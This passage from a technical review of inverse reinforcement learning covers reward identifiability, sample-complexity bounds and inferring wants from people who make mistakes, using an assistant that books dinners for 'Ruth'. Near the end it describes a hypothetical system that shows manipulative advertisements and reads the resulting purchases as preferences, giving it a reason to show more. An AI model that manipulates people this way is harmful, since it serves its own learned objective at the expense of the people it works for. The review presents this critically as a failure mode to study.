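| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Noisy behaviour | Any potential shaping, and how the reward for an action is divided between its possible outcomes |
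| Flawless behaviour | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
| Exact scores for whole episodes | Shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Choices between gambles over whole episodes | The same, plus the scale of the rewards |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | Nothing else |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments their relative sizes |

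The first row includes a kind of ambiguity unrelated to potentials. Suppose the bistro turns Ruth away half the time. She would behave the same whether getting a table were worth 8 and being turned away 0, or both were worth 4.

Flawless behaviour reveals even less than noisy behaviour. A noisy Ruth would eventually try everything, but a perfectly rational Ruth would go to B and stay there whether arriving was worth 1 or 100. If she started in B, the assistant would never see her in A and would learn almost nothing about the rewards there.

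Nearly all this ambiguity is harmless when the goal is to find the best policy in the same environment. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that Google Maps' developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. The recommended routes use the same road network as the trips, so it matters little whether the learned reward is the drivers' true one.

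Error-free comparisons are the exception, because they reveal only an order, which isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. Comparing sequences can recover some of the missing information. If she prefers two dinners in a row at her second choice to one at her favourite followed by one at the worst, then with γ = 0.9 her second choice must be more than about 53% of the way from the worst to the favourite. How far such comparisons can narrow down the rewards depends on which sequences are possible.

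### What comparisons add

Noisy comparisons of clips are the most informative evidence in the table because they separate the reward for a step from the value of where it leads. Suppose the assistant asks Ruth to compare one step of staying in B with one step from B to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, she would choose staying 73% of the time with the true reward and 3% with the shaped reward. Comparing a single step with an empty clip, in which nothing happens, also fixes the zero point of the scale.

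This works only if she judges each clip by the reward within it and ignores the state she ends up in. Skalse and colleagues also warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, because many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the reward difference.

Whole episodes are less informative, because shaping changes the totals of all episodes from the same starting state by the same amount. Companies that train chatbots usually ask people to compare two replies to the same prompt. Those comparisons can't reveal a constant added to the reward of every reply to a given prompt, but this is harmless because a chatbot chooses between replies, not between prompts.

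### When the environment changes

Suppose the assistant has learned the shaped reward for A and B and stored it as a number for each state and action, so that staying in A is worth −0.5 and trying to go to B is worth −4. Then the road deteriorates, and only one attempt in ten to get from A to B succeeds. Let V be the value of trying until she gets there. Under the shaped reward,

V = −4 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9V)

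which gives about −16.3. Staying in A for ever is worth −5, so the assistant would keep her there. Under the true reward, she gets 1 only when she arrives, so the −4 becomes 0.1 and V is about 5.3. Staying in A is worth 0, so she should keep trying. The two rewards explain her past behaviour equally well and recommend opposite policies.

The assistant makes this mistake because the −4 includes a penalty of 5 for losing A's potential. It now applies that penalty to every attempt, including the nine in ten after which she remains in A. It could avoid the mistake by assigning the rewards to outcomes, with −4 for reaching B and −0.5 for remaining in A. Trying would then be worth about 0.3 and staying −5, which is the right order.

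But every attempt in the old data succeeded, so if a failed attempt might feel different to Ruth from choosing to stay, the assistant has no evidence about how bad failing is. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result. If the transition probabilities for a state and action have changed, then for any number, some reward function fits all the old data and makes that number the expected reward for that state and action in the new environment. The theorem requires rewards that can depend on the next state, so it doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action. Shaping alone can still cause problems for those, as the −4 shows.

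Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which this happened. Fu, Luo and Levine trained a simulated four-legged robot by a method that rewards behaving like the expert, then disabled two of its legs. The robot failed completely. When they instead used a method designed to separate the reward from the potential, it learned to crawl.

Other changes cause no problems. If a restaurant closes, Ruth loses some options, but the remaining ones lead to the same places as before, so shaping still doesn't affect their order. The assistant can predict what she will do without knowing her true reward. It can also calculate how much better one booking policy is for her than another. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that using log π(a|s) as the reward gives the correct differences in value between policies,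 in units of λ, although it is almost certainly not the true reward.

### Assuming part of the answer

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. In a study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacement, because the cost of a new engine was known. For Ruth, the anchor might be staying at home, with a reward of zero.

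Kang explains how this determines everything else. If the anchor a₀ has a reward of zero and λ = 1, the long-run value of each state satisfies

V(s) = γ Σ T(s′|s, a₀) V(s′) − log π(a₀|s)

The assistant knows everything in this equation except V, and the equation has exactly one solution. If Ruth rarely stays at home in some state, her other options there must be valuable. Once the assistant knows V, the earlier formula gives the rewards. In the example with A and B, if we assume that staying in A and leaving B are both worth zero, the only possible potential is zero.

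Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit what behaviour the model can explain. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong assumed reward still fits perfectly, but its predictions for a new environment may fail. The two views are compatible, and together they imply that checking the fit can't reveal a bad anchor. For example, if evenings at home are pleasant in winter and miserable in summer, the assistant will attribute the difference to the restaurants.

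But an experiment can reveal the problem. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group changed its behaviour. One of them, on readers of serialized fiction, assumed that someone who stops reading a story gets nothing further from it, which is a fairly safe anchor.

Another approach is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Call two states linked if Ruth can reach either of them from the same state in one step by choosing different actions. When each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour determines such a reward, up to an added constant, if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The condition fails if the state includes the day of the week. Every Monday state leads to a Tuesday state, so adding 9 to the reward of every Monday state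 and subtracting 10 from that of every Tuesday state doesn't change her choices when γ = 0.9.

The method that taught the robot to crawl, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, relies on a similar assumption. It trains one network to represent the reward and another to represent the potential. Kang lists four conditions under which the first network recovers the true reward up to a constant:

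- the reward depends only on the state
- every action has a certain outcome
- the states are sufficiently connected and the data cover them
- training reaches its exact optimum

If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. Most real environments violate the second, and large networks rarely reach an exact optimum, so success in one simulation is limited evidence that the method recovers true rewards elsewhere.

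### Watching the same person in different conditions

A false reward that fits someone's behaviour in one environment may not fit their behaviour in a second. Suppose the assistant also sees Ruth when she cares less about the future, with γ = 0.5. Under the true reward for A and B, she would still go to B and stay there. Under the shaped reward, with the same numbers as before, she would leave B because the immediate 4.5 now outweighs the later losses, and she would then stay in A.

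Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors or two sets of transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that a computer can check. Each environment gives a formula for r(s, a) with its own unknown value for every state. Since the reward is the same in both environments, setting the formulas equal gives one linear equation for each state and action.

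With S states there are 2S unknown values, and the data determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the equations' coefficients have rank 2S − 1, which leaves the constant as the only degree of freedom. For A and B with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, there are four equations and four unknowns, and the rank is 3, as required. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if some non-trivial pair of potentials, one for each environment, changes it the same way in both.

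The condition can hold and still be of little use in practice, because when the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The theorem also assumes that the assistant knows both discount factors and that the reward is exactly the same in both cases, so watching Ruth and then Omar helps only if they want the same things.

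A deadline can replace the second environment. Suppose Ruth starts in A, has only two steps before she leaves town, and gets no reward afterwards. On the last step she has no future to plan for, so her choices reveal how she compares the two actions available in each place. Her first step then reveals how she compares being in A with being in B. From many such visits, the assistant can determine all four rewards up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove this for more general problems, provided the reward doesn't change over time and the person's actions can take them through the states in sufficiently varied ways.

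Observing Ruth in any number of environments can't fully identify her reward if the state includes something she can't influence, such as the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that evolves on its own. If she gets an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day, all her policies gain the same amount, so she behaves as she would if she didn't care about the sun. Missing this preference does no harm while the assistant books dinners in her own town, but it matters if the assistant starts booking her holidays, because the choice of destination affects how much sun she gets.

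### Letting the learner choose the conditions

The learner can vary the conditions itself instead of waiting for them to vary. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that if a learner can place a person in a series of suitably chosen environments, it can determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant and a scale. The scale stays unknown because they assume the person makes no mistakes.

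Choosing the conditions is especially important when people respond to each other. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a wildlife ranger who wants to learn what motivates a poacher. Suppose the ranger patrols a valley on half the days, chosen at random. Hunting there may be worth 4 to the poacher when the ranger is absent and −2 when the ranger is present, or it may be worth 1 either way. The average is 1 in both cases, so the poacher behaves the same, and the ranger can't learn from years of records whether extra patrols would deter the poacher.

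Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, the ranger cannot learn enough from any fixed strategy to guarantee a nearly optimal policy, however long the observation lasts. Their algorithm changes the patrols to test how the poacher responds. After K interactions, the ranger's loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case except by smaller factors. They assume that the poacher's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

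Often the learner needs only a good policy for a new environment, not the reward itself. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts also produces the best policy in a particular third environment. According to later work cited by Rawat and Rust, this kind of condition isn't sufficient with finite data, and the error depends on how different the training environments are.

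*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to limit that error when there is one source of demonstrations and one new environment. The obvious method learns the reward first and then plans with it, so a small error in the first step causes an error of similar size in the second. The paper's method solves both steps together in a way that cancels this direct effect. An experiment with a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. Both methods assume a value for the average reward in each state, much like an anchor. If that assumption is wrong, solving the steps together brings the learner closer to the wrong answer.

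### Beliefs and desires

All these results assume that Ruth knows how likely each outcome is. If she doesn't, her choices depend on her beliefs as well as her wants. Suppose she always picks the bistro, where a meal is worth 5 to her and there is always a table. She may avoid the grill because a meal there is worth only 4. Or it may be worth 8, but she thinks the grill is full half the time, so she expects a visit to be worth 4 on average. If the grill in fact always has a table, the assistant should book the bistro in the first case and the grill in the second.

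Rawat and Rust show that choices alone can't determine rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together. With 7,000 states and 20 actions, fully describing Ruth's beliefs takes up to 980 million transition probabilities, but her behaviour provides only 133,000 independent numbers.

The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Some recent methods avoid estimating these probabilities by learning directly from recorded transitions, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods implicitly rely on the same assumption. An assistant that used such a method would see that the grill always has a table and conclude that Ruth doesn't much like the food.

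The assumption that people's beliefs are accurate can fail even for experts. Professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving, so researchers can treat the reward as known (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and infer what the players believe about each type of serve. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues did this in 2025, with some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs, and concluded that distorted beliefs caused the players to serve suboptimally. An observer who assumed that the beliefs were accurate would have had to explain the same serves by a desire for something other than winning.

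## How much data inverse reinforcement learning needs

Even unlimited observation of Ruth's bookings can't determine her true reward, so theorists who want to count how many observations are needed must choose a different target. They usually choose the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the person's behaviour optimal. Unlimited data determine this set if the person makes no mistakes and the data cover every situation.

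Komanduru and Honorio (2019, 2021) instead considered only rewards that depend on the state alone and make the person's action better than the others by a fixed margin. Their 2021 paper showed that with two actions and S states, finding such a reward among a finite set of candidates can take on the order of S log S demonstrations, or about 460 for 100 states, ignoring constants. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) describe this result as the only earlier lower bound they know of.

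### What the set depends on

Suppose Ruth makes H decisions in a row. A reward function is feasible if and only if, at every step h, it has the form

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ p_h(s′|s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − A_h(s, a)

Here p_h gives the probabilities of the next states, V is any function that assigns a value to each state at each step (and is zero after the last step), and A is a penalty. The penalty is zero for actions Ruth sometimes takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. The terms with V are potential shaping again. To calculate the set, the assistant needs to know only which actions Ruth ever takes and where each action leads.

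Metelli and colleagues limit rewards to between −1 and 1. They count an estimated set of rewards as accurate to within ε if every reward in it differs from some reward in the true set by at most ε at every state, action and step, and vice versa. The learner must achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ.

Some natural assumptions about the reward make this target unstable. Suppose Ruth always books the bistro, which has live music on 50.1% of evenings, while the other restaurants have it on 50%. If her reward depends only on whether there is music, she must like music or be indifferent to it. But if the assistant estimates the bistro's figure at 49.9%, it concludes that she dislikes music or is indifferent to it. The true set contains a reward of 1 for music and −1 for silence, while the nearest reward in the estimated set is 0 for both, an error of 1. The error stays this large however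 close the estimate is to the bistro's true figure, as long as the two fall on opposite sides of 50%.

Without the restriction, the assistant could explain her choice by adding a tiny reward for the bistro itself. Metelli and colleagues find similar jumps if the reward must stay the same over time or if her action must be best by a fixed margin. Cao and colleagues showed that a state-only reward can remove ambiguity when the assistant knows the environment exactly. However, a state-only reward can also magnify small errors in what the assistant knows.

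### Five billion samples

In Metelli and colleagues' setting, the learner can try any action in any state at any step. Each trial is one sample. It reveals one randomly drawn next state and one action that the person would have taken in the original state. For S states and A actions, they prove that some problems require at least

Ω((H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S))

samples. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 5 billion.

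Most of this follows from the formula for feasible rewards. The values V can be as large as H, so an error in the transition probabilities can cause an error H times as large in the reward. The assistant therefore needs probabilities accurate to about ε/H, which is 0.01 here. Estimating a distribution over S outcomes that precisely takes on the order of SH²/ε² draws, or a million, for each of the 5,000 combinations of state, action and step.

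Metelli and colleagues construct two kinds of hard problem to show that no method can avoid needing this much data. In one, each action leads to one of two lasting outcomes. The two are equally likely for every action except one that Ruth never takes, which is slightly more likely to lead to the first outcome. Any reward that favours the first outcome must also explain why she passes up that action, so the learner has to find out which action it is. The difference in probability is on the order of ε/H. Telling a 51% chance from a 50% chance takes on the order of 10,000 trials per action, and more if the learner must be very confident.

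The extra factor of S comes from the other construction. Ruth's usual action leads to about S next states with equal probability, while each alternative makes half of them slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The number of ways to split the states like this grows exponentially with S. If two splits differ substantially, some reward is feasible under one and far from feasible under the other, so the learner has to find out which half most of the states are in. Repeating these constructions across all states and steps gives the full bound.

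A simple algorithm that samples every combination equally often matches the bound up to constants and logarithmic factors, but those factors are large. The lower bound is proven only for at least 12 steps and δ of at most 1/32. With 12 steps and δ = 0.03, it shows that some problem needs at least about 1.8 million samples, while the proven upper limit for the algorithm is hundreds of billions. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how the number of samples grows than for estimating how many a particular problem needs.

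All of these samples are for learning the environment, because the theorem assumes that the learner already knows the person's policy. If Ruth always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, learning her policy takes one question for each of the 1,000 combinations of state and step. If she varies between equally good actions, the learner has to see each one at least once. When she takes each such action at least 10% of the time, Metelli and colleagues' bound for δ = 0.05 is about 3,600 questions. The bound grows without limit as that minimum frequency approaches zero.

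So if the assistant already knew how bookings affect her budget and her future options, it could calculate the feasible set after 1,000 answers, which is still a lot to ask of one person but far fewer than 5 billion.

### Comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

A real assistant can't put Ruth in any situation it likes. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study learners that either have only recorded episodes of H steps or can explore from a fixed starting state. They measure an error by its effect on a policy's value, averaged over the states that the policy visits, so errors in unreachable states don't matter.

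Their method for recorded data lowers the estimated reward of any action that the records cover poorly. This keeps the learned reward from exceeding the true one, so a planner won't choose actions whose high reward is only an estimation error. When the recordings show only the expert, the method needs on the order of H³S log N/ε² episodes, where N measures how many candidate rewards the learner must consider. If any reward is possible, log N is about S, which gives a billion episodes in the running example. If prior knowledge leaves only 1,000 candidates, log N is about 7 and the method needs 70 million. These guarantees apply only to situations that the expert visits.

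For a learner that explores, they prove an upper bound of about H⁴SA log N/ε² episodes, but only for ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. In the running example, that threshold is about 6 × 10⁻²⁶, so the theorem gives no guarantee at ε = 0.1. Their lower bound has the smaller of S and A where the upper bound has log N, so the two bounds depend on the number of states in the same way only when there are at least as many actions as states, which is true of few real problems.

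Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is "not much harder than standard RL". In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) give a later bound that makes the comparison more precise. Exploring well enough to plan for one known reward takes on the order of (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ) episodes. Exploring well enough to judge every possible reward replaces log(1/δ) with S + log(1/δ), which multiplies the number of episodes by about 34 in the running example. They also prove that ordinary reinforcement learning needs this larger number if the learner must explore before anyone tells it the reward, so the extra episodes come from having to prepare for any reward.

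### From membership to degree of fit

The number of states, S, is a serious obstacle when it runs into the billions, as it did when Ruth's enjoyment depended on her past month of restaurant visits. Theorists often avoid it by assuming a linear MDP, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even under this assumption, the learner still needs on the order of S observations of the expert to learn the feasible set, because the expert might act differently in any state the learner hasn't checked.

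The definition of the set is also very strict. Lazzati and colleagues' example is a person who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1, and so always eats the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake is nearly right, but the feasible set excludes it just as firmly as a reward that favours the soup. They replace membership with a measure of how badly the reward fits:

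C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r)

Here J*(r) is the highest expected total any policy can achieve under reward r, and J_E(r) is the total the expert's behaviour achieves. The nearly right reward has C = 0.01. A reward that assigns −1 to both the muffin and the cake and 1 to the soup has C = 2. The feasible set consists of the rewards with C = 0.

The CATY-IRL algorithm explores the environment without using the demonstrations. Given a candidate reward, it estimates J* from the exploration data and J_E from the demonstrations, and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. The table gives the order of the algorithm's upper bounds, without logarithmic factors. The figures in brackets are for the running example, with d = 10.

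| Assumptions | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states, any reward | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² (150 million) | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² (5 billion) |
| Finite states, linear reward | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² (3 million) | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² (5 billion) |
| Linear MDP | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² (3 million) | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² (1.3 billion) |

In a linear MDP, neither the number of demonstrations nor the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of states, S. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the expert's total reward depends only on how much of each feature she gets on average at each step, and the assistant can estimate those averages without seeing her in every state. The amount of exploration is independent of S only when the transitions are also linear in the features.

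The figures are still very large, partly because ε now limits the error in the total over ten steps instead of in each reward. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that linear MDPs are too restrictive for many real applications, and they didn't test the algorithm in practice.

A reward can have a low C and still be far from the true one. If we give the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1, C is again only 0.01, although the values for the cake and the soup are completely wrong. The person never ate either, so her behaviour contains no evidence about which she prefers.

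### Fast rates for noisy experts

Far fewer demonstrations can be enough if the learner knows the environment and the person's choices are noisy in a known way. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and uses the noisy-choice model from the previous section. The learner looks for the weights under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best possible behaviour. This is close to minimizing C, except that behaviour also earns a bonus for randomness. Without the bonus, a reward of zero everywhere would always give the smallest shortfall.

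Earlier results guaranteed only that the learner's excess error shrinks like 1/√n with n demonstrations, so reducing it tenfold took 100 times as much data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n, so ten times as much data is enough. The error here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the predicted distribution of behaviour differs from the real one. The squared error in the weights also shrinks like 1/n, which means that halving the unsquared error still takes four times as many demonstrations.

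If each action's outcome is certain and the model is correct, the expected KL divergence is about d/(2n) for d features and a large number n of demonstrations. With 10 features and 1,000 demonstrations, it is about 0.005. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's probability for any event, such as Ruth visiting the bistro at least twice, is then off by at most about five percentage points on average.

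The proof works because noise gives the learner's score a smooth curve around the best weights, so the data can identify them. It assumes that any change in the weights would change the person's behaviour, which excludes the ambiguities caused by reward shaping. It doesn't require demonstrations that cover every state. If no reward in the model fits the person, the learner approaches the best available approximation at the same rate, but more data doesn't reduce the remaining error.

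In the deterministic case, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. When outcomes are random, the learner may use more data than necessary. Maximum likelihood might avoid this, but it requires solving a non-convex problem, which may be hard. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both fast and optimal in its use of data, even with few states.

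### Experts who fall short by a known amount

C can also be used when the person isn't optimal. Suppose the assistant knows that the total reward from Ruth's bookings falls short of the best policy's total by between L and U. For this case, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines the feasible set as the rewards r for which C(r) lies between L and U. If L is above zero, this excludes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy then has a total of zero and there is no shortfall.

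Their extended algorithm needs the same order of exploration for such experts as for optimal ones. They also cover learners that can't explore and have only a fixed set of recordings. For these learners, the bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest combination of state, action and step that the recorded behaviour can produce.

Several imperfect people can together reveal more than any one of them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with an upper limit on how far each person falls short of optimal behaviour, and keep only the rewards consistent with every limit. If the limits are correct, each new demonstrator can only shrink this set of rewards, and the true reward stays in it. They prove that a suitable variety of demonstrators can narrow the set to the one an optimal expert's demonstrations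 would leave, even if none of them is close to optimal.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The method picked the remaining reward that best separated the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. They then measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A standard method that fits one reward to all the data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the demonstrators' common mistakes as evidence of what they wanted.

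In another test, they trained a small language model on five simulated demonstrators, each of which could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The improvement depends on correct limits. If the assistant assumes that someone falls short by at most 0.1 when the true figure is 0.3, it discards the true reward, and more demonstrations can't recover it. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune, starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually. They give no bound of their own on the number of demonstrations.

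### Planning less far ahead

With little data, a learner may do better by assuming that the person looks less far ahead than she really does. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can choose its own discount factor γ, up to the person's true discount factor γ₀. For rewards between 0 and 1 and N observed actions, they bound the loss from following the learned policy by

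(2/(1 − γ)²) √(log(S·M/(2δ))/(2N)) + (γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

where M is the number of policies that could be optimal. The square-root term comes from having limited data and grows with γ. The other term is the cost of planning too short-sightedly and disappears when γ = γ₀.

Suppose there are 100 states and 5 actions, γ₀ is 0.95, δ is 0.05 and any of the 5¹⁰⁰ policies could be optimal. With 100,000 observations, the bound is 23 at the true value of 0.95 and reaches its minimum of 15.7 at γ ≈ 0.88. With a million observations, the true value gives the lowest bound, 7.3. But the largest possible loss is only 20, so the bound is a poor guide to how well the learner will do. If the observations came from random states, about 760 would probably be enough to see the person's action in every state.

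Xu and colleagues also argue that M grows with γ, so a short horizon prevents overfitting by leaving fewer policies to choose from. This argument seems to need a tighter restriction on rewards than their definition gives. Their definition allows a reward of 1 for following any given policy and 0 for anything else. That reward makes the policy optimal at every γ, so M would always be 5¹⁰⁰ in this example. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is still a reason to use a shorter horizon when data are scarce.

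They also suggest a practical method that doesn't depend on the bound, which is to fit the reward with several values of γ and keep the one that best predicts demonstrations left out of the fitting. On four test tasks, horizons shorter than the true one often gave better policies when there were few demonstrations.

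## Inferring wants from people who make unknown mistakes

Ruth wants to eat healthily, but she walks home past a bakery and often buys a doughnut. An assistant that treats her mistakes as random will conclude that she values doughnuts above her health. If it knew that she gives in to temptations when they are close, it could conclude from the same walks that she values her health more.

Most of the theorems so far assume that the learner knows how a person's wants lead to her choices. An assistant that doesn't know this has to infer both Ruth's wants and her mistakes from the same behaviour.

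### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all her skill and biases. Her behaviour is p(R). They assume that the learner already knows the environment and her whole policy, so it can predict everything she will do but still has to work out p and R.

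Suppose Ruth always orders fish. At least three explanations fit:

- she likes fish and orders what she likes most
- she dislikes fish and orders what she likes least
- she has no preferences and orders fish whatever the reward

For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, so a perfectly rational person behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the opposite. The planner in the third explanation ignores its input and outputs Ruth's actual policy, so it fits any reward function.

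Watching Ruth in new environments doesn't help, because she and her double behave identically in every new environment. With a correct behavioural model, watching her in new environments can remove some of the remaining ambiguity.

An assistant that can't rule out any reward function can't act safely. If it has to choose between fish and steak for Ruth, flipping a coin limits the worst case best, but her expected loss can still be half that of the worst possible mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that extends this to behaviour over time. For any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

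### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually choose a simple one. The theory that Ruth is anti-rational sounds contrived, so a preference for simplicity might seem to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A few extra instructions can make the shortest program that produces a planner and reward function fitting Ruth's behaviour also run the planner on the reward function, which gives her policy. A few more turn that policy into a planner that ignores its input, and pair it with a reward of zero. The explanation that she wants nothing is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest explanation. Adding one minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner's input reverses what she wants in any explanation,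 without changing the behaviour it predicts.

A planner that ignores the reward can be almost as simple as a realistic planner and reward function. Suppose the realistic pair takes 5,000 bits. The planner that ignores the reward can contain the same 5,000-bit program and use it to compute Ruth's actions, except that the whole calculation now counts as habit. It doesn't need a table of what she does in each situation, which would take about 30,000 bits for 7,000 states with 20 possible bookings in each.

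A better objection is that the few extra instructions matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves the probability of an explanation, so 20 bits make it about a million times less likely. The theorem ignores differences of this size, so it doesn't show that the prior gives Ruth and her double equal odds. However, the odds depend on details of the programming language, such as whether "maximize" or "minimize" is easier to write. Nothing Ruth does can correct the odds, because both explanations fit all her behaviour.

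So even if the true explanation is as simple as possible, it is only about as simple as the false ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include many such details. It would also depend on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and sometimes change when a person hears a new argument. They argue for this informally and don't claim to have proved it.

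Counting running time as well as program length doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the simplest false explanations, but a learner could still combine two of them, for instance by attributing half of Ruth's actions to habit and half to a liking for whatever she does.

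### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, poses a similar problem informally. In his "easy goal inference problem", the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. The problem is easy only in that the learner faces no limits on questions, data or computing time. Christiano considers it wide open.

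His main argument is that the learner can't use predictive accuracy as a guide. A perfect model of Ruth would let the assistant copy her choices exactly, including the doughnuts. To do better, the assistant has to know which parts of her behaviour to discard, and that depends entirely on its model of her mistakes. Two models can predict her behaviour equally well even if only one treats the doughnuts as a mistake, so testing their predictions can't show which model is right.

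The learner also can't infer what Ruth wants from what her brain is optimizing. Christiano suspects that the most principled account of what it optimizes would be something like reproductive success, which is not what she wants from an assistant.

He thinks simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. The difficulty also matters less when the aim is only to match a human expert. It is most serious when an AI system is supposed to make better decisions than any person it could learn from.

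A wrong model of mistakes can also make manipulation look like good service. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like the products. The purchases could mean either that the buyers are rational and the advertisements revealed what they wanted, or that the advertisements made them act against their wants. A system that accepts the first explanation has a reason to show more of these advertisements.

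### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and behaviour alone can't justify them. People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

One possible assumption concerns what happens inside a person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. Her call is sensible under either of two opposite wants. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and trust his confidence more than the odds.

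If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to find out whether she was calculating the odds or studying Bob's manner, but they would have to know which variables represent the cards and which represent Bob. Similarly, if Alice is human, they would have to work out what her brain activity represents.

A learner can also observe people on tasks where it already knows the reward, learn how they make mistakes, and account for those mistakes when it infers what they want from other tasks. Suppose the assistant pays Ruth to choose between pairs of options that are worth the same to her, and she picks the one listed first 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, being listed first affects her choices as much as one extra unit of reward. If she also picks the bistro over the noodle bar 73% of the time when the bistro is listed first, the assistant should conclude that she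 likes them equally. Without the earlier choices, it would have concluded that the bistro was worth one unit more to her.

This assumes that Ruth makes the same mistakes in both settings, although she may be more careful when choosing her own dinner. It also assumes that she wants what the practice tasks reward, and that choosing the first option is a mistake rather than a preference for following suggestions.

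Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations instead of specifying them by hand. One of their approaches started with a model of a nearly rational person and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that this work ran into significant practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) skips the separate model of mistakes and trains a network on examples with known rewards to map behaviour directly to rewards. It too relies on those examples representing the people and tasks that come later.

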